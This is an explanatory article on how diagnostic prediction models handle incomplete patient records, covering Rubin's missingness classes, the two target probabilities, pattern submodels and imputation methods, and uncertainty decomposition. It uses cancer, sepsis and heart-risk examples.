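# Missing data in machine-learning diagnosis: the risks of predicting from incomplete records

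## Why patient records are incomplete and why it matters to diagnostic models

A diagnostic prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms, blood tests and scans, to estimate the probability that the patient has a particular disease. These facts are called predictors. Developers build the models from the records of past patients, and doctors or hospital software then apply them to new patients. The records of both groups have gaps. Some models give no result when a predictor is missing, but many return a probability anyway. The problem now extends beyond research because nearly 96% of American hospitals keep certified electronic records (Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues, 2025, *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*), and software can take predictors directly from those records.

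### From inputs to a probability

In *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis*, Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2025) built two models for British general practitioners (GPs) that estimate the probability that an adult has an undiagnosed cancer. Model A uses age, sex, deprivation, smoking, alcohol, body mass index (BMI), family history, existing illnesses and symptoms. Model B adds common blood tests. Both models estimate a separate probability for each type of cancer, and the sum of these is the probability of any cancer. UK guidance recommends urgent referral above 3%, so GPs can use the estimates directly when deciding whom to refer.

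The method underneath is logistic regression, one of the simplest in the field. For a single disease the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)))

where each x is a predictor and each b is a weight that the developers estimate from past patients. Take a toy version with invented weights: start at −5, add 0.5 for every decade of age past 40, and add 1.2 if the patient has lost weight without trying. For a 70-year-old with weight loss the sum is −2.3 and the probability 9.1%. Without weight loss the sum is −3.5 and the probability 2.9%, just under the referral line. If nobody asked about weight, one term in the sum has no value, and the formula by itself gives nothing at all. Something has to go in that place before a number can come out.

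A diagnostic model goes through three main stages. In development, researchers choose the predictors and estimate their weights. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland did this with the records of 7.46 million adults in England. In validation, researchers test the finished model on patients whose records were not used to build it. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland used 2.64 million other adults in England and 2.74 million in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In deployment, the model is used on new patients whose diagnosis nobody knows yet.

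Validation studies usually report two properties. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In the English validation group, Model B scored 0.876 for men and 0.844 for women. Model A, which leaves out the blood tests, scored only 0.002 lower for each. However, the researchers filled in an estimate where a patient had no blood result, so the comparison does not isolate what a real test adds.

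The other property is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the disease occurs. Among patients with a prediction of 3%, about three in a hundred should turn out to have cancer. A model can have a good AUROC and still be poorly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked. If a fault halved every probability, the ranking would stay the same, but many patients would fall below the referral threshold. The cancer models were well calibrated in England but predicted too many cancers in the other three nations. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland attribute this mostly to the records there, which were not linked to hospital or cancer-registry files, so some cancers were probably not counted.

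### How a predictor comes to be absent

Patient records often lack a measurement because nobody took it. *What is Hiding in Medicine's Dark Matter?* (Suzen, Mirkes and colleagues, 2024) analysed 56,042 electronic assessments of children arriving at the emergency department of Leicester Royal Infirmary. Each assessment has eight items. A nurse can quickly judge four of them, such as alertness and effort of breathing, but has to measure pulse, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation. Each of these four measurements was missing from about half the records. Only 45% of records were complete, and 32% had none of the eight items.

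If each item had gone missing independently, about 67 records would have been complete, but 25,114 were. Items therefore tend to go missing together. A computer failure, which the researchers name as one cause, could explain that pattern, but the measured items were also missing more often than expected when the quick items were normal. Suzen and colleagues conclude that staff saw a child who was obviously well and felt no need to go on. Other children went to immediate treatment before anyone could assess them, so a missing pulse reading can belong to a very healthy child or a very sick one.

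Other gaps come from the patient. Someone with a head injury, for example, may be unable to list their medicines (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, *Prediction with Missing Data*, 2026). Others can answer but prefer not to, particularly when the question is sensitive (Wilcox, Djahel and Giagos, *Identifying the Main Causes of Medical Data Incompleteness*). In health surveys, every step is voluntary. In the survey data behind *Estimating Trends in Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2025), 44% of adults aged 40 to 74 lacked something that a laboratory-based heart-risk score needs, mainly because they had not taken part in the nurse's visit or given blood. Clinic staff also hold back from asking some questions. *Completeness of individual characteristic data in UK pulmonary rehabilitation* (2026) cites interviews in which staff felt uncomfortable asking about ethnicity and unable to justify the question.

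A fact can also come up in the consultation without entering the record in a usable form. In *Quality of Cancer-Related Clinical Coding in Primary Care in North Central London* (Bhuiya, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), GPs said they sometimes prefer to type notes as free text because searching for a code interrupts the conversation. Family history is often recorded this way, so a model that reads only coded fields misses information the doctor has. The number of codes adds to the problem, since the records contained 479 different ones for a family history of cancer. GPs also said that payment schemes influence what they code.

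The last kind of gap occurs when care recorded in one system is missing from another. In *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, Thuraisingam, Marasinghe and colleagues (2025) looked in GP records for total knee replacements, which hospitals perform. Australian GP records showed 72 per 100,000 patients, against a national rate of 218. In Canada the figures were 0.84 and 200. A model running on the GP's system would have no record of most of these operations.

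A result can also be missing because the model makes its prediction before the result is available. *Serial 12-Lead Electrocardiogram–Based Deep-Learning Model for Hospital Admission Prediction* (2025) made predictions for emergency heart patients early in their stay. By the prediction cutoff, 60.2% had no result for creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, and six of the nine laboratory values were missing in more than 90% of patients. Creatinine was missing in 10.4% of patients with at least two heart tracings, who had typically spent longer in the department by the cutoff.

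### How incomplete routine records are

The London project examined the GP records of more than 1.4 million adults in October 2023. In the previous two years, 41.9% had a weight or BMI recorded, 44.8% had a smoking status and 18% had any information about alcohol. Only 14.8% had ever had a code for a family history of cancer. The cancer models described above use all four as predictors and run on records of this kind.

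Hospital data are not reliably more complete, and completeness does not always improve over time. Lactate is a blood test that helps doctors judge how severe sepsis is. In the American-style dataset of hospital stays used in *Trends and Predictors of 90-Day Sepsis-Associated Readmissions Among Adults Hospitalized With Sepsis* (2026), the share of sepsis patients with no lactate result available rose from 32.9% in 2018 to 50.4% in 2025. The dataset did not identify hospitals, so it can't show whether doctors ordered fewer tests or different hospitals supplied the data. Gurupur and colleagues put the usual rate of missing data at 15 to 30% for key clinical variables, and often much higher for laboratory and social data.

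Such percentages can overstate or understate how much information is missing. Many fields are blank because they do not apply. For example, a man has no pregnancy test, and a patient who had no operation has no time of operation. Suzen and colleagues report an anecdotal estimate that over 90% of the cells in a hospital dataset are empty, mostly for this reason. A blank can also stand for "no". Many of the Londoners without a code for family history presumably have no such history, but the record does not distinguish them from people whom nobody asked. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland followed a common convention and counted a condition as absent unless the GP record contained it, so a percentage of missing values would not show where this information was missing.

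The gaps are also uneven across patients. People who see their GP frequently have fuller records, and Thuraisingam and colleagues note that these people tend to be sicker or to have better access to care.

### Three classes of missing data

Researchers still use the three classes of missing data that the statistician Donald Rubin defined in 1976. The classes differ in why a value is missing, and in particular whether the chance that it is missing depends on the value itself. Suzen and colleagues illustrate all three with the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness on which a fully alert patient gets the highest score.

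Data are *missing completely at random* when their absence is unrelated to any patient data, recorded or not, such as when a staff member forgets to write down a score. The patients with a score are then a fair sample of all patients, so the missing scores reduce the amount of data without biasing it.

Data are *missing at random* when their absence is related only to observed data. The name misleads many readers, because the gaps have a cause. For example, staff may have no time to enter a patient's score on a crowded night. If the record shows how crowded the department was, analysts can correct for the gap by comparing patients seen when it was similarly crowded.

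Data are *missing not at random* when whether a value is missing is still related to the value itself after accounting for the observed data. For example, staff may not score the consciousness of a patient who walks in talking because it is plainly normal, so high scores are missing more often than low ones. An estimate based on the recorded scores will then be too low, and collecting more data in the same way will not correct it.

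Whether a missing value belongs to the second or third class depends on what else is in the record. Suppose that crowded nights also bring sicker patients and that nobody logged the crowding. The values missing from those nights would then be missing not at random, even though the staff behaved in the same way. Analysts usually cannot tell from the data which class applies, because the values that would decide it are the ones they lack, so they have to argue from knowledge of how the clinic works.

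### A gap in the training data and a gap in the patient's record

Developers who find values missing from some patients' records can draw on data from thousands or millions of others. They can exclude the incomplete patients, drop the predictor, or estimate the missing values statistically (imputation). *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) excluded 761 patients with no blood pressure reading and dropped cholesterol tests as a predictor because too few patients had them. It considered imputing the missing blood pressures, but the other predictors were so weakly related to blood pressure that the estimates would have had an uncertainty of about 37 mmHg.

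Hippisley-Cox and Coupland warn that if GPs record only the severe cases of a symptom, the model's formula may give that symptom too much weight. The error would then affect predictions for every later patient, including those whose own records are complete.

A deployed model predicts for one patient at a time, so excluding a patient with missing data means giving no prediction. Some methods used in development also stop working. Multiple imputation, the standard method for research data, fills each gap several times with plausible values, which it estimates partly from the outcome. A new patient's outcome is unknown, and Catoire and colleagues observe that the method generally cannot be applied to a single person. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* that a gap's class in Rubin's scheme can also change between development and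 deployment. For example, a patient may be unable to list their medicines because of a brain injury. Developers know afterwards who had the injury and can take it into account, so the gap may count as missing at random. In the emergency room nobody knows about the injury yet, so the same gap is missing not at random.

Tsvetanova and colleagues simulated 600 combinations of conditions, each with 100,000 patients for developing a model and 100,000 for validating it. They found that when a model's users may leave predictors blank, researchers should handle blanks in the validation data the same way the deployed model will. Otherwise the published accuracy is generally biased. Commonly used combinations of methods often handle blanks differently in validation and deployment.

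When a model is in use, someone can still fill a gap by asking the patient or running a test, which developers working from old records cannot do. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland expect doctors to do this when using their models, and consider missing data unlikely to be a significant problem there. This is reasonable for smoking or weight, which a GP can find out in a minute, but a blood test takes longer. Some models also run outside any consultation. The hospital model in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) produced a new score for every adult inpatient every 15 minutes, using whatever values the record then held. Clinicians did not see the scores in that study, but such a schedule leaves little time to fill gaps before each score.

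Heart-risk calculators differ in how they handle missing data. PREVENT, a set of equations that requires kidney and cholesterol results, gave no score for 237 of the 1,461 patients in *AI-powered retinal imaging for early ASCVD risk stratification* (2026), mostly because one of those results was missing. The web page for QRISK3, a British calculator of ten-year risk, has the instruction "Leave blank if unknown" beside cholesterol, blood pressure and BMI. According to *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* (2025), the algorithm fills in values typical of the patient's age and sex, treats a patient of unknown smoking status as a non-smoker, and assumes that a patient with no diabetes record does not have diabetes. The UK's guideline body recommends collecting the real values, as *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual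 decision making* (2019) points out, but the calculator does not require them.

QRISK3 can return a prediction when some of its predictors are missing, a property researchers call tolerance of missing data. Many diagnostic models also have this property, by various means, and it spares patients a wait for results that may never come. It also lets a doctor get a probability before anyone has finished the assessment, which may make an incomplete assessment easier to accept.

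## What a prediction from an incomplete record estimates

When a patient's record has gaps, the probability a model returns can estimate how often the disease occurs either among all patients with the same observed values or among only those who also lack the same predictors. Catoire and colleagues drew this distinction in March 2026 to explain why statisticians had reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about which methods work when data are missing.

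### Two probabilities from one record

Let Y be the outcome (1 if the patient has the disease, 0 if not), X the complete set of predictors and xₒ the values observed in this patient. Let m be the observation pattern, the list of which predictors are present and which are absent. The two quantities are then

Missingness-unconditional: Pr(Y | xₒ)

Missingness-conditional: Pr(Y | xₒ, m)

Catoire and colleagues describe a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether the patient uses anticoagulants, medicines that slow clotting. An injured patient may be unable to answer. If the answer is missing, the missingness-unconditional probability is the rate of brain injury among all patients, because the model has no observed value to use. The missingness-conditional probability is the rate among patients who gave no answer, which is higher. The two probabilities also differ for patients who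 do answer, because being able to name one's medicines is evidence against a severe injury.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 patients have a brain injury, and that 6 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90 cannot answer a question. For a patient who does not answer, the missingness-unconditional probability of injury is 10%, which is the rate among all 100 patients. The missingness-conditional probability is 40%, because 6 of the 15 patients who cannot answer have an injury. Both probabilities are correct for the group they describe. Among the 85 patients who answer, 4 have an injury, or 4.7%.

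The two probabilities are equal when the observation pattern gives no further information about the outcome among patients with the same observed values. Gaps caused by a broken laboratory analyser would meet this condition, as would gaps that occur on crowded nights if the model's inputs always include how crowded the department was. Data can be missing at random without meeting the condition. For example, a gap caused by the outcome, like the missing answer about medicines, can count as missing at random in the development data, yet it carries information about the outcome.

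Sometimes knowing which values were recorded changes the estimated risk only for patients with incomplete records. For example, staff may skip the consciousness score of a patient who is plainly alert, so a missing score suggests a normal value and a lower risk. If the score is in the record, the fact that someone entered it adds nothing to the diagnosis beyond the score itself.

### Why prediction can do without missing at random

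Most of the theory of missing data concerns inference, or estimating how predictors relate to an outcome across a whole population. An analyst might want to know how much the probability of cancer rises with weight loss in everyone, including people whose weight nobody recorded. The missing-at-random assumption lets the analyst fill in their missing values using similar people with complete records. If the assumption doesn't hold, standard methods such as multiple imputation generally give biased estimates of how the predictors relate to the outcome.

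Predicting the missingness-conditional probability is easier. Suppose a new patient has no cholesterol result. Past records include patients of the same age and sex who also had no result, and show which of them had the disease. The share who did is the probability the model has to predict. This works whether or not the data are missing at random, because it does not require knowing what the patients' cholesterol was or why it was not measured.

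The missingness-unconditional probability is harder to obtain. For a patient with a high cholesterol reading, it is the rate of disease among all patients with high cholesterol, including those whose cholesterol nobody measured. Developers cannot tell from the records which unmeasured patients have high cholesterol, so they have to make an assumption about them. Catoire and colleagues show that an assumption somewhat weaker than missing at random is enough.

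The same reasoning applies to the simplest method, which is to discard every incomplete record. A model trained this way estimates the rate of disease among patients with complete records. That rate is appropriate for a new patient whose record is complete, regardless of why other records have gaps, but it may not be for other patients.

Prediction does not need the assumption. This matters in practice because researchers generally consider naturally occurring missing data to be missing not at random, as *Imputation for prediction* (2024) notes.

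### What the theorems guarantee

The difficulty is the number of observation patterns. If each of 10 predictors can be recorded or missing, there are 1,024 possible patterns, and with 50 predictors there are more than a thousand trillion. No dataset has enough patients to cover that many.

In *Missing data and prediction*, Mercaldo and Blume (2018) studied pattern submodels, which are separate models for each observation pattern, and gave a short proof that this approach is optimal. The expected error over all patients is the average of the expected errors within each pattern, weighted by the pattern's frequency. Minimizing the error within every pattern therefore minimizes the overall error.

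The result holds only for models of the same type, so it does not show that a set of logistic regressions would beat a single neural network. It also requires a measure of error that averages over patients, which rules out AUROC because AUROC compares patients with different patterns. Each pattern needs enough records. New patients must also have gaps for the same reasons as past ones, so the guarantee no longer applies if doctors change which tests they order.

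Mercaldo and Blume tested pattern submodels on 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients, predicting a physiology score from ten measurements. Only 23 of the 1,024 possible patterns of missing measurements occurred. On the data as recorded, pattern submodels and multiple imputation were about equally accurate. The researchers then added 25 points to the score of every patient without a blood oxygen measurement, so that its absence strongly predicted the score. After this change, pattern submodels had about half the error of multiple imputation. The experiment shows how large the advantage of pattern submodels can be, but that advantage appeared only after the researchers altered the scores.

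A more common approach is to fill each gap with an estimate and train one model on the completed data. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) proved in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* that this too gives the best possible prediction for almost any way of filling the gaps, even if the estimates are inaccurate or the data are missing not at random. Suppose the developers replace every missing cholesterol value with 5.0137. Hardly any real patient has exactly that value, so a flexible model can learn that 5.0137 means "not measured". In general, the filled-in records for each pattern of missing values lie on their own surface in the space of possible records, and these surfaces almost never coincide. The model can therefore identify the pattern from the filled-in values, and it learns to predict the missingness-conditional probability.

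The theorem assumes unlimited data, continuous predictors and a learning method that can approximate any relationship. Smoking status is not continuous, so if a model treats a patient of unknown status as a non-smoker, as QRISK3 does, the record becomes identical to that of a real non-smoker and no learning method can tell them apart. The theorem also assumes that gaps carry information about the outcome only through the values of the predictors. Strictly, this rules out the brain-injury example, in which the outcome itself causes the gap. Mercaldo and Blume's proof does not have this restriction.

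Filling gaps with good estimates can make learning harder. A filled-in record may look almost the same as a complete one that calls for a different prediction, so the ideal model's predictions have to change abruptly between them. Models need more data to learn such jumps, which Le Morvan and colleagues proved are generally unavoidable when the estimates are perfect averages. In simulations with 50 predictors, half of all values missing and 100,000 training records, networks trained on perfect averages still came close to the optimum. When values were missing not at random, however, networks using two ordinary filling methods became markedly more accurate once the researchers added missing indicators, which are extra inputs that mark the absent values. The indicators would have been unnecessary with unlimited data, so even 100,000 records were too few for the networks to learn the patterns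 without them.

Neither theorem covers a model that is trained on complete records and then used on records whose gaps have been filled in. Josse, Prost and colleagues (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, give a small example of the error this can cause. Let a predictor X take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let the expected outcome be X². If X is missing, the correct prediction is the average of X², which is 1/3. Putting the average of X into the formula instead gives (1/2)², or 1/4. Similarly, the risk of a patient with average values is not the same as the average risk across patients. Josse and colleagues proved that averaging the predictions over many plausible values corrects this error when gaps depend only on predictors that are always observed. If the absence of a value carries information about the outcome, no way of filling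 the gap is enough unless the model's input also shows that the value was missing.

### The 2026 simulations and the trauma patients

Catoire and colleagues tested their account on simulated patients with two predictors, one of which could be missing. For each of five causes of missingness, they generated 701 pairs of datasets, with 1,000 records for development and 1,000 for testing, and raised the expected share of missing values from 0 to 70%.

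When gaps were completely random or depended only on the other predictor, the two probabilities were equal and the methods performed about equally well. When gaps depended on the missing value, the outcome or both, the best missingness-conditional prediction had a lower error than the best missingness-unconditional one. Methods that used the observation pattern came close to the error of the best missingness-conditional prediction under all five causes. Multiple imputation without the pattern came close to the best missingness-unconditional prediction when gaps depended on the outcome alone, but was close to neither when gaps depended on the missing value. The conditions favoured the theory because the models were simple and the cause of the gaps was the same in development and testing.

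The researchers also used the records of 678 adults who arrived at a Bordeaux trauma centre after high-speed accidents, 147 of whom (21.7%) turned out to have severe injuries. The predictors were age, altered mental status, a clotting disorder and low blood oxygen. All four were recorded for 424 patients. Information on blood oxygen was missing for 33% of the severely injured and 14% of the others. Of the 121 patients without it, 48 (40%) were severely injured, compared with 99 of the remaining 557 (18%). Before the other predictors are considered, patients missing this information were therefore more than twice as likely to be severely injured as those who had it recorded.

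Catoire and colleagues compared the methods using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Pattern submodels scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with missing indicators 0.299. They take the pattern submodels' low score as a sign that the observation pattern carried information.

The scores are weak evidence for that. Predicting the overall rate of 21.7% for every patient would have scored about 0.170, so pattern submodels were barely better than no model, and the other two methods were worse. The researchers attribute the poor result with indicators to a model that was too simple, because it did not let one predictor's effect change when another was missing. That does not explain why ordinary multiple imputation scored 0.229 on the 424 complete records, which had nothing to fill in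 at prediction time, while pattern submodels scored 0.129. Something other than the handling of missing values may have gone wrong. Pattern submodels did worse than multiple imputation in most of the rare patterns. For example, among the 15 patients who lacked both the oxygen and the clotting information, they scored 0.343 against 0.236.

### When the best possible prediction is a poor guide

In these theorems, the best possible prediction is the one with the lowest average error any model could achieve from the available information. That error can still be large, and the prediction can still lead to the wrong treatment.

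Imagine 1,000 patients whose records are identical and all lack the same test. If doctors ran it, a quarter of the patients would test positive and have a 40% risk of disease, and the rest would test negative and have a 4% risk. Assume that the test is absent for reasons unrelated to its result or the disease, so that the two target probabilities are equal. The correct prediction for every patient is

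0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 4% = 13%

The prediction is perfectly calibrated, since 130 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. But if doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, they will treat no one. With the test results, they would treat the 250 patients who tested positive, including 100 of the 130 who have the disease.

The doctors have read the 13% correctly. A threshold of 20% implies that treating one ill patient is worth up to four unnecessary treatments. Treating all 1,000 patients would mean 870 unnecessary treatments to reach 130 ill people, or nearly seven for each, so treating nobody is better than treating everyone. But the doctors could also run the test. The threshold model in *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) includes this option. It has a lower threshold below which doctors withhold treatment, an upper threshold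 above which they treat at once, and a range between the two in which they gather more information first.

Filling in the missing test result with its most likely value would make the prediction worse. Most of these patients would test negative, so every missing result would be filled in as negative. The model would then return 4% for everyone and predict 40 cases where there are 130. *Predicting missing values* (2026) notes more generally that methods that look for the single best estimate ignore the part of a missing value that cannot be predicted from the observed data.

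A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates the uncertainty caused by the gap from the rest:

Var(Y | xₒ) = E[Var(Y | X) | xₒ] + Var(E[Y | X] | xₒ)

Var(Y | xₒ) is the total uncertainty about the outcome given the observed values. For a binary outcome that occurs with probability p, it equals p(1 − p), which here is 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.1131.

The term E[Var(Y | X) | xₒ] is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if doctors knew the value of every predictor. In the example it is 0.25 × (0.40 × 0.60) + 0.75 × (0.04 × 0.96) = 0.0888. It is large because even the complete record does not determine who has the disease.

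Var(E[Y | X] | xₒ) measures how much the predicted risk would vary with the missing values. Here the risk would go from 13% to either 40% or 4%, so the term is 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.13)² + 0.75 × (0.04 − 0.13)² = 0.0243. This is the uncertainty that the test would remove, and the full split is

0.1131 = 0.0888 + 0.0243

The missing test accounts for about a fifth of the total variance, but its result would change the treatment of a quarter of the patients. The variance does not depend on where the treatment threshold lies, so a test that accounts for a small share of it can still change many treatment decisions when the threshold falls between the risks implied by the test's possible results.

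In a hypothetical second group, the missing test is unrelated to the disease. Each patient's risk is 13% whatever the result, so the split is 0.1131 = 0.1131 + 0. The probability and total uncertainty are the same as in the first group, but running the test would be pointless. The 13% alone doesn't show which group a patient belongs to.

Obtaining a missing value can make a patient's outcome less certain. In the first group, a positive test raises the variance from 0.1131 to 0.24, because a 40% risk is closer to an even chance, while a negative test lowers it to 0.0384. The positive test is still useful to the doctor because it moves the patient across the treatment threshold. In *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) proved that losing more predictors never reduces uncertainty on average, provided that the gaps are completely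 random and carry no information about the outcome. They also give an example in which losing predictors reduces uncertainty for some individual patients.

The same-decision probability, which *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) credits to Choi and colleagues, is a more direct measure for decisions. It is the probability that the decision would stay the same if the unobserved values were known. This probability is 75% in the first group and 100% in the second.

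Storlie, Therneau and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Inference with Missing Data in Patient Alert Systems*, applied the law of total variance to an alert system for deteriorating patients at the Mayo Clinic. Every patient in the development data lacked at least one predictor, and the average patient lacked 25. Their model gives a range of plausible risks for each patient and calculates how much of the spread comes from each missing value. For two patients whose range included the alarm threshold, the researchers filled in the most influential missing value, recalculated, and repeated this until the whole range was above or below the threshold. They drew these values at random from the model because the real ones had never been measured. The example therefore demonstrates the calculation but doesn't show that patients would benefit.

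The usual validation measures would not reveal the problem in the 13% example, because calibration there is perfect. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* also found that, in heart-risk prediction, modelling choices such as how to handle missing data changed individual patients' predicted risks considerably, and conventional performance measures did not detect these changes. Doctors rarely get a breakdown of the uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, most models let users calculate only a single estimate of risk.

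## Filling in missing values and using the gaps as information

Suppose a GP wants to know a 60-year-old man's risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. His BMI is 34, and nobody has measured his cholesterol ratio, which is total cholesterol divided by HDL ("good") cholesterol. In a toy logistic regression with invented weights, his other predictors add up to −4.0 and each point of the ratio adds 0.4:

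P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(−4.0 + 0.4 × ratio)))

Developers can either substitute a value for the missing ratio or build a model that accepts missing values. The common methods handle this man's record as follows.

| Method | What the model receives for cholesterol | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value | 3.5 | 6.9% |
| Average for men | 4.4 | 9.6% |
| Regression imputation | 5.2, estimated from his BMI | 12.8% |
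| Multiple imputation | 3.6, 4.6, 5.1, 5.7 and 7.0 in turn | 13.6% on average |
| Missing indicator | 4.4, plus a mark that the value is missing | 7.3% |
| Pattern submodel | Nothing, because a different formula applies | 7.6% |
| Decision tree | A blank, which follows a default branch | 6.0% |

In England, doctors consider statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) when a patient's risk is at least 10%, so the choice of method determines whether they would consider them for this man. The example assumes that doctors mostly test men they are worried about, so untested men are healthier than expected from their other predictors. This is why the indicator, the submodel and the tree give lower risks than regression imputation.

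### Averages and normal values

The simplest method fills every gap in a measurement with the same value, usually the average of the recorded values. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) reports an average cholesterol ratio of 4.4 for men and 3.7 for women in its data. Developers therefore get a better guess by calculating the average separately for each sex, and they can divide patients further by age or ethnicity. The method still assumes that each patient is typical of the group. A high BMI suggests an above-average ratio, but if the ratio is missing, the model receives 4.4 for a man with a high BMI and for a thin man of the same age.

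For a categorical predictor, the substitute for a missing value is the most common category. For most illnesses that is "no", so the model treats the patient as not having the illness. Tsvetanova and colleagues note that researchers sometimes call this the "risk factor absent" approach.

Older intensive-care scores extend the idea to laboratory tests. APACHE II (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation, 1985) gives points for measurements, such as temperature and sodium, that are outside the normal range. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, 1996) scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. By convention, both give zero points for a measurement that nobody took, the same as for a normal result. The justification is that intensive-care doctors test for the problems they suspect, so a test they did not order would probably have been normal.

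When a missing value is wrongly assumed to be normal, the error can only make a SOFA score too low. For example, a previously healthy patient with an infection might have a kidney result that scores 1 point and an unmeasured bilirubin, a measure of liver function, that would score 2. The recorded total would be 1 instead of 3. The 2016 international definition of sepsis requires a rise of at least 2 points, so this patient would not meet it based on the recorded score.

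### Estimates from the rest of the record

Regression imputation uses a second model to predict the missing value from the patient's other predictors. Suppose that among men who had the test, the ratio averages 4.4 at a BMI of 26 and rises by 0.1 for each additional point of BMI. The man's estimated ratio is then 4.4 + 0.1 × (34 − 26) = 5.2, and the main formula returns 12.8%. This assumes that BMI and cholesterol have the same relationship in untested men as in tested ones, which would be false if, for example, doctors skipped the test in heavy men who had good earlier results that were not in the record.

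The main formula treats 5.2 as if it were a laboratory result, although ratios vary widely among men with a BMI of 34. Multiple imputation instead draws several plausible values and runs the formula on each. The five values in the table average 5.2, but the five risks average 13.6%, because the high values raise the risk more than the low values reduce it. The risks range from 7.2% to 23.1%. If the software displays this range, the doctor can see how much the prediction depends on the missing test.

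Mühlemann, Stange and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators*, tested such methods on SCORE2, a European heart-risk calculator, using data on 359 women from a hospital in Bern. For one of their invented patients, a 60-year-old smoker with a systolic blood pressure of 150, SCORE2 gives a risk of 11.2%. When they hid her blood pressure and both cholesterol values, filling in averages gave 8.2%, estimates from her age and BMI gave 8.5%, and multiple imputation gave 7.7%. None of the three methods recovered her high blood pressure, because nothing else in her record indicated it.

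A more elaborate estimate can also be worse for a particular patient. For a 65-year-old woman with a BMI of 37, filling the gaps with plain averages gave a risk of 4.0%, close to the full SCORE2 result of 4.3%. Estimates that took her weight into account gave 5.3%, because her blood pressure was much lower than her weight suggested. When only total cholesterol was missing, both methods were off by about 0.14 percentage points on average across the 359 women.

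### Multiple imputation for a single new patient

The usual form of multiple imputation, called chained equations, needs a whole dataset. It starts by filling each gap with a random draw from the observed values. It then takes one incomplete predictor at a time, fits a regression of that predictor on the others, and replaces the filled-in values with draws from the regression. After several rounds it has one completed dataset, and it repeats the process to make more. A clinic can't fit a regression to one patient's record, so it would need either the original patients' data or a copy of the fitted imputation models.

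The imputation regressions used in development also have to include the outcome, which in this case is whether each patient went on to have a heart attack. Without it, the random draws of cholesterol for patients who had a heart attack are no higher than those for similar patients who did not, and the model learns too small a weight for cholesterol. But a new patient's outcome isn't known yet, so the draws for that patient have to leave it out and no longer match the ones used in development. Regression imputation avoids this problem because it adds no random noise. Tsvetanova and colleagues cite studies showing that its regressions should never include the outcome.

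Real-time imputation gets round the need for a dataset. Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time handling of Missing Predictor Values when implementing and using prediction models*, observe that existing methods often require immediate access to data from similar patients, which makes them unsuitable for routine care. The alternative is for developers to do the statistical work in advance and store a summary of it with the model. One version stores only the average of each predictor and the covariances, which measure how the predictors vary together. If the predictors follow a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions), the expected values of the unobserved ones are

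x̂ᵤ = μᵤ + Σᵤₒ Σₒₒ⁻¹ (xₒ − μₒ)

Here xₒ contains the patient's observed values, and μᵤ and μₒ are the averages of the unobserved and observed predictors. Σₒₒ contains the covariances among the observed predictors, and Σᵤₒ contains those between the unobserved and observed predictors. When BMI is the only observed predictor, the formula reduces to the earlier calculation, 4.4 + 0.1 × (34 − 26). The stored covariances also give the spread around the estimate, so the software can draw several values and show a range without using other patients' records. In its full 2021 paper, the team recommended multiple imputation based on either this approach or a stored regression for each predictor.

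Sometimes imputation is the only way to fill a gap. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a model for predicting nausea after surgery that ran in the electronic record while patients were under anaesthetic and could not answer questions. The imputation strategy in *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings* starts from facts that are always available when an operation begins, such as age, sex and whether the patient will go home the same day. The COVID-19 models in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* draw five values for each gap from stored imputation models and can report the range of the resulting probabilities as well as their average.

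*Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults*, the protocol for a model of blood-clot risk, plans to use a simpler method, filling in missing numerical values with the median, because multiple imputation would probably require the hospital to run additional models in real time.

### Missing indicators, submodels and default branches

The blood-clot protocol adds a "missing/unknown" category to categorical predictors, because a missing result can itself carry information. The equivalent for a numerical predictor is a missing indicator, which equals 1 if the value is missing and 0 otherwise. Developers still fill in the missing value, and the regression estimates a weight for the indicator.

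In the toy example the filled-in value is 4.4 and the indicator's weight is −0.3, so the sum is −4.0 + 1.76 − 0.3 = −2.54 and the risk is 7.3%. The choice of filled-in value makes no difference in an ordinary regression. If the developers had used 0, the indicator's weight would have been 1.46 and the sum would still be −2.54.

A basic logistic regression with missingness indicators makes the same adjustment for every untested patient. If a missing test were reassuring in young patients but worrying in old ones, the developers would have to add a term combining age and missingness. The method also assumes that doctors' reasons for not testing stay the same after the model is developed. It is more compact than pattern submodels, since ten predictors need at most ten indicators.

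A pattern submodel for the man leaves out cholesterol and gets its weights only from patients who are also missing that value. BMI typically has a larger weight in such a model because it captures part of cholesterol's effect. His predictors add up to −2.5 in this model, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 7.6%.

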